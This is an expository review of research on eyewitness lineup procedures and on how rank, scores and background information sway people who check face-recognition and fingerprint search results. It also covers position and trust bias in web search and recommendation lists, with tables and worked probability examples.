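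The dispute was about how to measure performance. Early studies used the diagnosticity ratio, which divides the rate of correct identifications by the rate at which witnesses accuse the innocent suspect. But this ratio usually rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling the culprit from anyone else.

An experiment by Kaesler and colleagues with 589 participants illustrates the problem. The researchers did not designate an innocent suspect, so the ratios below assume that such a suspect would have received one-sixth of the choices from target-absent lineups.

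| Choices counted | Culprit identified when present | Anyone chosen when culprit absent | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequential, all choices | 58% | 43% | 8.1 |
| Simultaneous, all choices | 71% | 57% | 7.5 |
| Simultaneous, confidence above 50 out of 100 | 63% | 40% | 9.6 |

The sequential lineup looks better in the first two rows. The third row uses the same participants as the second but treats their least confident choices as rejections. In that row, participants choose the culprit more often from the simultaneous lineup than from the sequential one, and make fewer false choices. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show why a ratio from a single level of caution cannot establish which procedure is better.

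Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis compares procedures at many levels of caution. Researchers first count only the most confident identifications, then gradually add less confident ones. At each step, they plot the share of culprits identified against the share of innocent suspects identified. The procedure with the higher curve is better because it identifies more culprits for the same rate of false identifications. The National Academies conclude from such studies that simultaneous lineups have a "small but consistent" advantage.

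Psychologists disagree about where that advantage comes from. John Wixted and Laura Mickes argue that seeing the faces together helps witnesses discount features that everyone shares. If all six men have brown hair, hair color can't help pick out the culprit, so the witness can concentrate on features that differ, such as the shape of the eyes. On this view, comparing faces helps witnesses, which is nearly the opposite of what Lindsay and Wells had assumed.

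Kaesler and colleagues doubt that witnesses' memories work any better in simultaneous lineups. The curve for sequential lineups can be lower even if witnesses' memories are just as good, because a witness who says yes to the second face never sees the culprit in fifth place. The researchers modelled the two procedures separately, using data from 22 older studies, their own experiment and eight newer studies. They found that witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups, but that there was little or no difference in how well their memories let them tell the culprit from other people. A police force that wants the best results can still prefer simultaneous lineups without knowing whether Wixted and Mickes are right about why they work better.

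Even the greater caution seen with sequential lineups depends on how the lineup is run. In the experiments of Winter and colleagues, participants guessed far more often when they saw the faces one at a time (*g* = 0.75) than when they saw them together (0.45, after the longer video). Participants in the sequential lineup went through all six faces even if they had already said yes, and only their last yes counted, so they could still replace an early choice.

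A field trial by Wells, Nancy Steblay and Jennifer Dysart also let witnesses keep viewing the lineup after identifying someone, because police usually allow this. The researchers randomly assigned 494 witnesses of real crimes to either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous* presents the trial as favouring the sequential lineup. Field trials have the advantage of using real witnesses, but they cannot settle which procedure better separates the guilty from the innocent, because researchers rarely know for certain whether the suspects are guilty.

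The dispute is a reason to doubt that showing the candidates in a list one by one would make people better at judging them. It might make people choose less often, but a warning can do that too.

### Asking for more than one choice

A single choice discards much of what a witness could report. Suppose two witnesses rate how likely each of six faces is to be the culprit, out of 100. One gives ratings of 70, 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the other gives 70, 65, 60, 60, 55 and 50. If the police ask only for a choice, both pick the first face, but the ratings show that the second witness can barely tell the faces apart.

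Even one confidence rating, given after the choice, can be very informative. In Kaesler and colleagues' experiment, roughly half the lineups contained the culprit. Across both procedures, participants were right in 56 of the 63 choices (89%) they made with confidence above 90, but in only 17 of the 73 choices (23%) they made with confidence of 50 or less. As with the scores of a face search, these percentages would be lower if the culprit were absent more often.

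The National Academies' guide reports a dispute about how far courts can rely on witnesses' confidence ratings. Wixted and colleagues found that confidence predicts accuracy well if police record it at the first identification, the lineup is fair, and the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. Critics reply that courts often cannot verify those conditions. A remark as slight as "Nice work!" can also distort a witness's confidence afterwards.

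Another approach asks the witness only about resemblance and leaves the decision to a statistical rule. Sergei Gepshtein, Thomas Albright and colleagues published such a method in 2020. The witness sees two faces at a time and says which looks more like the culprit. Six faces make 15 pairs, and the answers are used to place the faces on a scale of resemblance. According to the National Academies, laboratory studies show that the approach is feasible and highly accurate, but it still needs testing in real cases.

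Even with paired comparisons, some face will rank first when the culprit is not in the lineup, because each answer is a relative judgement. Someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it counts as an identification. The advantage is that this rule is explicit and the same for every witness.

### From lineups to search lists

A candidate list from a face search looks much like a lineup, but it has no fillers, so the police might investigate anyone on it.

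Suppose that witnesses never detect the culprit's absence, that the lineup is fair, and that they guess 40% of the time (*dA* = 0, *b* = 0, *g* = 0.4). These values are close to the estimates for simultaneous lineups. In a target-absent lineup of six, the chance that a witness picks the innocent suspect is

0.4 × 1/6 = 6.7%.

The witness picks a filler 33.3% of the time, which wastes police time but accuses nobody, and rejects the lineup 60% of the time. Suppose a reader treats a target-absent list of six search results the same way. The reader also chooses someone 40% of the time, but every choice is a false identification of a possible suspect. The reader's rate of false identifications is six times the witness's, although the reader is no more careless.

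If the reader guesses as often as before, a longer list does not make a false identification less likely. With 20 candidates, the average risk to each falls to 2%, but the overall chance is still 40%.

Fillers also let police estimate how often witnesses guess, even when nobody knows who is guilty. In a British lineup with eight fillers, witnesses who guess will pick a filler eight times as often as the suspect, if their guesses are spread evenly. If 40% of identifications are of fillers, as in the English field study, then roughly another 5% are guesses in which the witness picked the suspect by chance. An agency cannot make this estimate from its search records, because it cannot tell wrong choices from right ones unless someone has added known-innocent faces to the list.

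The other faces on a search list are also unusually hard to reject. The National Academies advise choosing fillers who match the witness's description of the culprit but don't otherwise resemble the suspect. They cite research showing that fillers from very large databases tend to look more like the suspect, which leads witnesses to pick fillers more often. A face search selects for resemblance much more strongly, because it returns the faces most similar to the probe from among millions of pictures.

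Lineups and search lists also differ in the evidence against the people shown. In 2020, a panel appointed by the American Psychology-Law Society recommended that police have documented grounds for suspecting someone before they put that person in a lineup. Some police forces do not follow this rule, but they could. People on a search list may have no connection to the crime except a resemblance. If police then build a lineup around one of them, as they did with Dillon, that resemblance can make the fillers protect that person less than the calculation suggests.

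The largest difference is that a witness at a lineup relies on memory, while someone reviewing a search list compares pictures. Both have to decide how much resemblance is enough, but the reviewer can look at the probe again, enlarge it and check for a scar or the shape of an ear. With good photographs, reviewers may therefore notice far more often than witnesses that the right person is absent, so the estimates of *dP* and *dA* from lineups should not be applied to reviewers. The filler calculation transfers better to search lists because it depends only on how often people choose someone from a target-absent list.

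How reviewers respond to a poor probe is less clear. Winter and colleagues' participants guessed more after seeing the culprits only briefly. Merino and colleagues found overconfidence with degraded photographs, which suggests that a blurred picture may not make reviewers cautious either.

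## How rank, score and background information sway people who check face and fingerprint matches

Someone who reviews search results may see which candidate the software ranked first, how high that candidate scored, and whether that person has a criminal record. Police should keep this kind of information from a witness at a lineup. Each of these details can change how a reviewer judges the same two pictures.

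### The top of a fingerprint list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares it with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then decides whether any of them match. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) varied where the matching print appeared in such lists. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each containing 15 prints, as part of their normal casework.

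The examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, and they made them even when the right print was further down. The position of the right print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive.

Paying most attention to the top of the list is reasonable. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a system that puts 95% of its hits in first place, and warn that its users may start to skip the other candidates. An examiner who did so would miss one hit in twenty and would rarely find out, because the result would look the same as if the person were not in the database. Misses are already more common than false matches. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints but wrongly matched only 0.1% of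 the others, and they write that the Dutch police see similar rates.

### Face lists without ranks or scores

Reviewing faces is hard even when the software shows no ranks or scores. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million passport holders for the eight faces most similar to each of a set of Australian passport application photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces, showed no scores, and asked participants to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

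In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of the candidate lists for adults and 39% of those for children. In the second, which allowed 18 seconds per list, passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as untrained people (47.6%). Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every applicant who was there.

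Seven specialist facial examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They missed the applicant about as often as the other groups but were less likely to choose the wrong person. Years of service made no measurable difference for examiners or ordinary reviewers.

Software has improved greatly since 2015, but its lists may be no easier to review. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes a study in which Clothier and colleagues compared older and newer programs. People using the newer programs' lists found the right face less often when it was present and rejected the list less often when it was absent, because the wrong candidates were better lookalikes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports a similar result for single pairs of faces. Reviewers accepted more pairs of different people when the algorithm had given those pairs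 higher similarity scores, which suggests that people tend to make the same errors as the software.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how list length affects novices and experienced reviewers. Lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices than shorter lists, and reviewers took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When a search of the list failed, reviewers tended to guess, and many of those guesses were wrong. They seem to start guessing just when they have some evidence that the right person is missing, because they have looked through the whole list without recognizing anyone.

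### Labels, scores and criminal records

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how an earlier decision affects people's judgements of face pairs. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, who each judged 12 pairs. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had made that decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite label.

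| Label shown | Said "same" when the faces were the same person's | Said "same" when they were different people's |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how readily people said "same" but did not clearly change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. More volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than said they distrusted a computer's (8%), but labels from both sources swayed them equally.

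Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used short candidate lists instead of pairs. They asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two robbery cases. In each case, participants compared a real surveillance picture with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity from 1 to 7, then chose one candidate or "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates through a reverse image search and presumed them all innocent, so "none of them" was the right answer in both cases.

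In one case, each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score", and 110 of the 149 participants (74%) chose someone. In the other, each came with a line about his past, and 84 of 148 participants (57%) chose someone. The researchers paired the scores and background lines with the faces at random.

| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of the choices made |
|---|---:|---:|
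| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the robbery | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked more like the robber, but they were no more likely to choose him. The criminal record had a weaker effect on the ratings but a strong effect on the choices. Twenty-two participants even chose the man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed he had been in prison but not when. That is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors in a short test about what they had seen.

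The experiment cannot separate the effect of score from that of rank. The candidate with 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, so the ratings may reflect the score, the position or both. Nobody judged the same list without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores contributed to the 74%. The two cases used different faces of different races, so the gap between 74% and 57% does not show that scores are more harmful than biographies. Neither list contained the robber, so the experiment could not test whether scores help people find him.

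The participants were not professionals, but many people who run real searches also have little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Professionals can be swayed too. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

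A previous conviction may be a good reason to investigate someone. But if it has already swayed the examiner towards declaring a match, a detective who hears about both the match and the conviction will count the conviction twice.

### Hiding the order and the scores

The most cautious remedy that Stewart and Kukucka discuss is to remove the biographical details, hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. According to Gibb and Riemen, Dutch police examiners see each candidate's print, file number and score, but not a name. The force is considering hiding the score and shuffling the list as well, though Gibb and Riemen think this needs more research.

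White and colleagues gave the passport officers shuffled lists without scores, and the officers were still wrong about half the time. Shuffling can stop reviewers from favouring the software's top-ranked candidate, but it does not make similar faces easier to tell apart.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as in a sequential lineup, but a later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, had 180 untrained people look for a face in lists of 50, the number that the Italian police's software returns. When the face was absent, participants made fewer false alarms if they saw a whole group of faces together than if they saw four or one at a time. Participants studied the face for five seconds beforehand, so the task was partly a memory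 test, but they could also call up a side-by-side comparison.

The main argument against shuffling is that the order carries information. Suppose a fingerprint system puts 95% of its hits first and spreads the rest evenly over places 2 to 20. An examiner who works down the ranked list reaches the right print after 1.5 comparisons on average. A shuffled list raises the average to 10.5, giving a tired examiner more time to make a mistake. Scores are informative too. For the invented police force described earlier, a high score raised the probability that the first candidate was right from 40% to 81%.

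Experiments with random scores and labels show how easily people can be influenced, but not whether real ones do more harm than good. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes experiments with advice from a real system that made no errors on the test. Participants compared pairs of faces, 10% of which showed different people. The advice made them more accurate, but they often overruled it, and nobody equalled the system's perfect score. When the system gave only the word "match" or "mismatch", participants also became more inclined to call a pair a match, so they made more errors on the pairs that showed different people.

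Stewart and Kukucka reply that a correct decision based on irrelevant information has no value as an expert's opinion, because it did not come from the expert's skill. This argument is strong when the opinion will be used in court, but weaker for a passport office that wants to catch as many duplicate applications as it can. It also applies better to a criminal record than to a similarity score, which is at least computed from the faces.

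### Judging first and seeing the score later

A compromise is to withhold the software's score until the reviewer has compared the faces and recorded a decision. The reviewer may then change the decision, but the record shows both versions. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but someone reading the file could see where it might have occurred.

Reviewers who see the score only after making up their minds may ignore it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. People who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. If reviewers of candidate lists behave similarly, a delayed score will do little harm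 when it is misleading, but also little good when it is right.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by combining decisions from the existing data. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten sets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The overall gain depended on the AI being right 77% of the time.

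If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the probability of a correct final answer is

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. With *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the combined accuracy is 83%, higher than that of a person or the AI alone. But one of the ten tasks was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people did correctly 51% of the time and the AI 87%. For that task the formula gives 69%, so people would have done better to accept the AI's answer. Combining judgements works well only if the people are good at the task, and White and colleagues' passport reviewers were not.

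Human and machine errors must also be reasonably independent. When the AI was wrong in Berger and colleagues' data, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, which suggests that the same cases mislead people and machines. This probably happens with faces too, since reviewers are worst at rejecting the pairs that software scores highly. Still, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (UNSW, Australia, 2018) reports that combining one examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm gave perfect accuracy on a face-matching test.

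In each of Berger and colleagues' tasks, the AI could answer yes or no, and no task involved choosing from a list. A ranked list always has a first candidate, so ranking someone first is a judgement about identity only if the software can also reject everyone, for example by applying a threshold.

The reviewer must also not know which candidate the software ranked first. Suppose a reviewer guesses on 40% of eight-face lists that don't include the person sought. If the faces are in random order and the guesses are spread evenly among them, the reviewer will pick the software's top candidate on 5% of the lists. A reviewer who can see the ranking and always guesses the first candidate will pick it on 40%. The true figure for shuffled lists is probably above 5%, since people often find the software's top candidate the most similar too, but agreement would still be far stronger evidence of a match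 than when the ranking is visible.

### Blind checks and known-innocent faces

A second examiner adds little if the first has already told them what to conclude. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an examiner who hands over a case saying "here is an easy identification". To prevent this, when an examiner in the Dutch police finds a possible match, two others analyse it separately, without seeing each other's work or any details of the crime. Each must analyse the mark from the crime scene before seeing the candidate's print. If they disagree, the force can call in three more examiners, and if those also disagree, the most cautious opinion prevails.

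Even under this procedure, the two checkers can infer what a colleague thought, because a mark reaches them only after that colleague has found a possible match. Mixing in some pairs that are known not to match would make this inference less reliable and show how often checkers approve a false match.

Search lists could include people known to be innocent. Wixted and Wells compared a lineup made up entirely of suspects to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Stewart and Kukucka apply the comparison to face searches and suggest adding similar-looking people who were dead when the crime took place. If these fillers came from the same gallery through the same search, they could resemble the probe as closely as the other candidates do. If they made up half of the list, they would attract about half of the wrong choices, and the agency would recognize those choices as errors. The other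 wrong choices would still go undetected, and reviewers would have a longer list to check. Heyer and colleagues found that longer lists are harmful in themselves.

In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) tested fillers with 541 students, who compared a blurred still from a crime video with either one mugshot or six. With one mugshot, they accepted 83% of the guilty suspects and 20% of the innocent ones. With six, they picked out only 65% of the guilty suspects, and when the culprit was absent they chose someone 59% of the time, even though they could look at the culprit's picture.

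Whether the fillers protected innocent suspects depends on how evenly they attracted those choices. If all six faces were equally tempting, an innocent suspect would be chosen 10% of the time, half as often as with a single mugshot. But the choices were concentrated on about three faces per lineup. An innocent suspect who was one of those three would be chosen about 23% of the time, slightly more often than with a single mugshot. Researchers had built these lineups to be fair for an earlier study, so good fillers are evidently hard to find.

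The fillers did not make the students better at comparing faces. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect performance and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.85 with one mugshot and 0.79 with six. It rose to 0.83 when the students also rated how sure they were that each face they rejected was not the culprit's. Yuen describes a similar pattern in a 2018 fingerprint experiment by Quigley-McBride and Wells. Fillers reduced false matches to suspects, but only because some of the wrong choices fell on fillers instead. They also slightly reduced correct matches.

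### Lineups built around a search result

Police often follow a face search with a photo lineup, as they did in Dillon's case. The lineup largely tests resemblance again, so if the software has found an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to pick that person too, especially if the police are less strict about resemblance when they choose the fillers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time. A pick is then ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the suspect had a 40% chance of being guilty beforehand, the pick raises that chance to 87%. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 40% of the time, the same pick raises the chance only to 50%, even though the witness may be just as confident.

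*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tested how the size of a mugshot gallery affects mistaken identifications. The researchers searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for the innocent person who most resembled each culprit. They put that person in a lineup with five fillers, who were ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery. The larger the gallery, the more likely participants were to make an incorrect identification, and the more confident they were in it. Police galleries can be over a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

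ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler count fourteen people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a face search. In at least seven of these cases, a witness had picked the person from a lineup that followed the search. The paper on the lineup experiment lists nine such arrests, including that of Jalil Richardson, who is not among the ACLU's fourteen. These counts include only publicly known cases, so they cannot show how often such lineups go wrong.

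In some of these cases the police made matters worse. Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes how a security guard near St. Louis first set aside Christopher Gatlin's photograph and chose another man. The detective told him to think about the attackers' features and to cover the tops of the heads in the photographs, as if the men were wearing hats. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!" In Detroit, a teacher had named a former student as the person who broke his phone. The police dropped that lead after a face search suggested Michael Oliver, and the teacher then picked Oliver from a lineup.

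An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for someone found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-search lead and a photo lineup. Indiana's rule is stronger because it prevents a misleading lineup identification, while Detroit's only limits how officers can use one.

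Neither rule covers officers who check the match by eye. Someone on a mailing list for investigators ran a bank's security picture through a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Detectives in Maryland, where the frauds had taken place, compared the pictures and thought the two women looked similar. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

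## Why the first search result or recommendation gets chosen

Fingerprint examiners make more false identifications of candidates at the top of a list, but the evidence comes from a small number of specialists. Web search offers far more evidence on the effects of rank, because search companies record enormous numbers of clicks and researchers can reorder results without users noticing. Position bias is the tendency to choose an item because of its place in a list.

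Click counts alone do not prove position bias. In the product searches analysed in *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), the click rate fell from 16.5% for the first product to 4.0% for the tenth, but the first products may simply have been better. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, got around this with a browser extension that secretly rearranged results on Google and Bing. More than 80 volunteers made about 57,000 ordinary searches with it over five months. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks, and when it moved the result down two places, the loss was more than half. Adding advertisements or shopping boxes as well raised the loss to 66%. (AI summaries above the results also draw clicks away, as a field experiment reported by PPC Land found.)

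### Looking and clicking

The usual explanation starts with attention. In the examination model, a user has to look at an item before clicking on it, and having looked, clicks only if the item is attractive:

P(click) = P(look) × P(attractive).

Suppose that 90% of users look at the first result, 80% at the second and 30% at the fifth, and that half of those who look at a certain page's entry find it attractive and click on it. The page would get clicks from 45% of users in first place (0.9 × 0.5), 40% in second and 15% in fifth. A page half as attractive would get clicks from 22.5% of users in first place, which is more than the better page would get in fifth.

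In this example, moving the page from first to second place reduces its clicks by only 11%, compared with the 42% that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured. For attention alone to explain their result, users would have to look at the second result only 58% as often as the first. Otherwise, something else must make people who see the page in second place less likely to click on it than those who see it in first. They may trust the ranking, or they may find what they want in the new first result and stop there.

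### Swapped and reversed results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tried to separate attention from trust by tracking students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. Some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the first two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected that the results had been manipulated. Other people, who did not know the original order, later judged which results looked more relevant.

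The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first much more. The table combines the normal and swapped pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked on the first | Clicked on the second |
|---|---:|---:|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the first result trust bias. But when students clicked the first result, they had looked at the second only 57% of the time. Some of these clicks may therefore reflect students stopping at the first acceptable result rather than trusting the ranking. This part of the study also had usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

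*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported that students strongly favoured higher links even when those links were less relevant. Students examined degraded lists more carefully but still did worse with them. The two papers share five authors and the same three orderings of results, so neither independently confirms the other.

In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) gave 30 science students normal and reversed lists of ten results in an imitation of Google. The best result received 70% of first clicks at the top of the normal list, but only 10% at the bottom of the reversed list. The worst result received 41% when the reversed order put it at the top. The researchers suggest that people may be "satisficing", or taking the first result that seems good enough, and note that the bias also appears in plain text lists without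 a search engine's branding.

Later evidence is less alarming. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, describe a 2016 repeat of the 2007 experiment with 25 German students. When the lists were reversed, the best result still received about half of the first clicks, despite being at the bottom of the page. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Many of the students were studying library and information science, and they rated relevance themselves after choosing, which may have made their choices look better. When Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, swapped the second and third results in a live test of its search engine, it also found that both position and quality mattered.

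### When people know the order is random

In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) separated the effect of beliefs about the ranking from the effect of the effort needed to move down a list. In each of ten rounds, 961 people chose one of ten products. Each product was worth a visible bonus, averaging 20 points, plus a hidden bonus, averaging 40, which participants could reveal for one point. One group saw products with high hidden bonuses near the top. The other two saw random orders, but only one of those groups knew the order was random.

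Even participants who knew that the order was random clicked more on products near the top. Moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. The effect was about the same for participants who had not been told the order was random. In the group whose top products really were better, the effect was nearly twice as large, at 0.55 points. That group had behaved like the others in the first round, so its members must have learned the pattern. In a second study, the researchers switched from an informative order to a random one without telling participants, who kept favouring the top products for several rounds.

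This suggests that reviewers of a shuffled list of face search results may still favour whoever comes first, even if they know the order is random.

### Clicking on a result and believing it

Clicking on a search result does not necessarily mean believing it. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman measured clicks and trust separately in three experiments with 3,196 people. Participants saw ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order, and clicked on the one they would use. They then saw the page again with one result highlighted and rated how trustworthy that result was. Participants clicked on higher results more often but did not rate accurate results as more trustworthy when those results appeared higher up.

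This is consistent with Joachims and colleagues, who use "trust" to mean an expectation that Google puts the most relevant pages first. People can rely on a ranking to decide what to read and still judge each source on its merits. But what they read can change what they believe. According to research reviewed in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), users are less likely to answer a question correctly when the results favour wrong information.

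### Grids, rows and headings

Replacing a vertical list with a grid seems to change which items benefit from position bias without removing the bias. Earlier studies reviewed in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) found that people look most at the top left corner of regular grids, much as they do in lists. In image searches with pictures of different sizes, they favour the middle.

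Kang and colleagues also analysed eye-tracking data from 87 people choosing films on Netflix-style pages. Each page had ten rows, one for each genre, and each row showed five films until the user scrolled it sideways. People paid little attention to the genre headings. In the top row, they looked at the first film on 91% of pages but at the heading on only 26%. Even when they read a heading, they had usually looked at films in that row first.

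The examination model also seemed to fail. The rows were in random order, so under the model, people who looked at a film should have been about equally likely to click on it in any row. But in the second column, they clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the top row and 1.3% in the sixth. Kang and colleagues compare this to trust bias, but every participant saw the same 30 pages, so each percentage depends on only 30 films. A few unusually appealing films in the top row could have produced much of the difference.

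The finding about headings is more certain and probably more useful. If a plant app groups its suggestions under "edible" and "poisonous", some users will look at the pictures without reading either word. An important warning is therefore safer on each candidate than above the group. Film posters may draw the eye more strongly than most candidate lists do, so users of those lists may skip headings less often.

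### Top picks and confidence scores

A "top pick" label says explicitly that the first item is the best, which the order only implies. In the experiment by Fong and colleagues, people favoured the top more strongly once they had learned that better products were there. A label that users believe, whether true or not, could have a similar effect without that learning.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises work in which people accepted recommendations with high confidence scores more often than those with low scores. Hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers.

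The effects on understanding are much weaker. In the same review, hedging did not improve accuracy, and explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject wrong ones. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a planning tool felt less confident in their decisions when its forecasts showed uncertainty, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they performed. Designers therefore cannot assume that users who become more hesitant have understood the uncertainty.

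A recommender's confidence may also mean something different from a classifier's. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026) treats confidence as a way to rank alternatives by how well they suit the user, without requiring the numbers to match a rate of correct answers. A film labelled a "93% match" can be a good suggestion even if 93% isn't the frequency of any outcome.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, warns that a confidence value by itself may not help people understand a result. It suggests that designers consider ordering results to imply confidence. This is sensible for film recommendations, but in an identification task it could mislead users, because the list has a first candidate even when the target is not on it. The same guidance generally advises against showing low-confidence results, which would help more if the confidence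 values were reliable.

### How many recommendations to show

A longer list is more likely to contain something the user wants but takes more effort to read. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this trade-off for a shopping assistant. The user describes what they want, the assistant shows *n* products, and the user picks the best. The assistant tries to maximize the average value of

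*U* − λ<sub>c</sub> × *I* − λ<sub>s</sub> × ln *n*,

where *U* is how well the chosen product suits the user, *I* is the amount of information in the description, and the two λs set the costs of describing and searching. Because the search cost is logarithmic, going from 10 products to 20 costs no more than going from one to two.

When the assistant picks products at random, weighted by how likely each is to be the user's favourite, the best policy can combine a partial description from the user with several suggested products. If the user leaves three features open and each has three possible levels, covering every combination takes 27 products. The best list length in the model therefore grows exponentially, as *n* = e^(α*d*), where *d* is the number of features that matter and α depends on the costs. For *d* = 15 and α = 0.15, Dong and colleagues give a list of 15 products, but their formula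 gives about 9.5. A list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18, and an α of 0.3 would give 90. Because small changes in α change the result so much, the model is better for understanding the trade-off than for choosing a list length.

The best policy changes if the assistant can give extra weight to the user's description. When there are many features, the assistant should then rely entirely on that description or entirely on a longer list, whichever takes less effort.

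None of this transfers easily to identification. In the model, every possible combination of features exists as a product, so a perfect answer is always available, and a near miss is almost as good. In a face search, the right person may be absent, and a near miss is an innocent lookalike. The model also assumes that users recognize the best product when they see it, but Heyer and colleagues found that people searching for a face made more mistakes with longer lists.

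Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) simulated voters who read arguments about a proposal. Five arguments on each side covered 46% of the relevant points, 15 covered 78%, and 30 covered 84%. Each extra argument could still add to the others, but any face added to a list that already contains the right person is a wrong one.

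### Why a click is not an identification

Participants in Fong and colleagues' experiment could adjust because they saw each product's hidden bonus as soon as they clicked. Police reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so habits formed in web searches, where the first result is often good, might persist in face searches, where the first result is often not good. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

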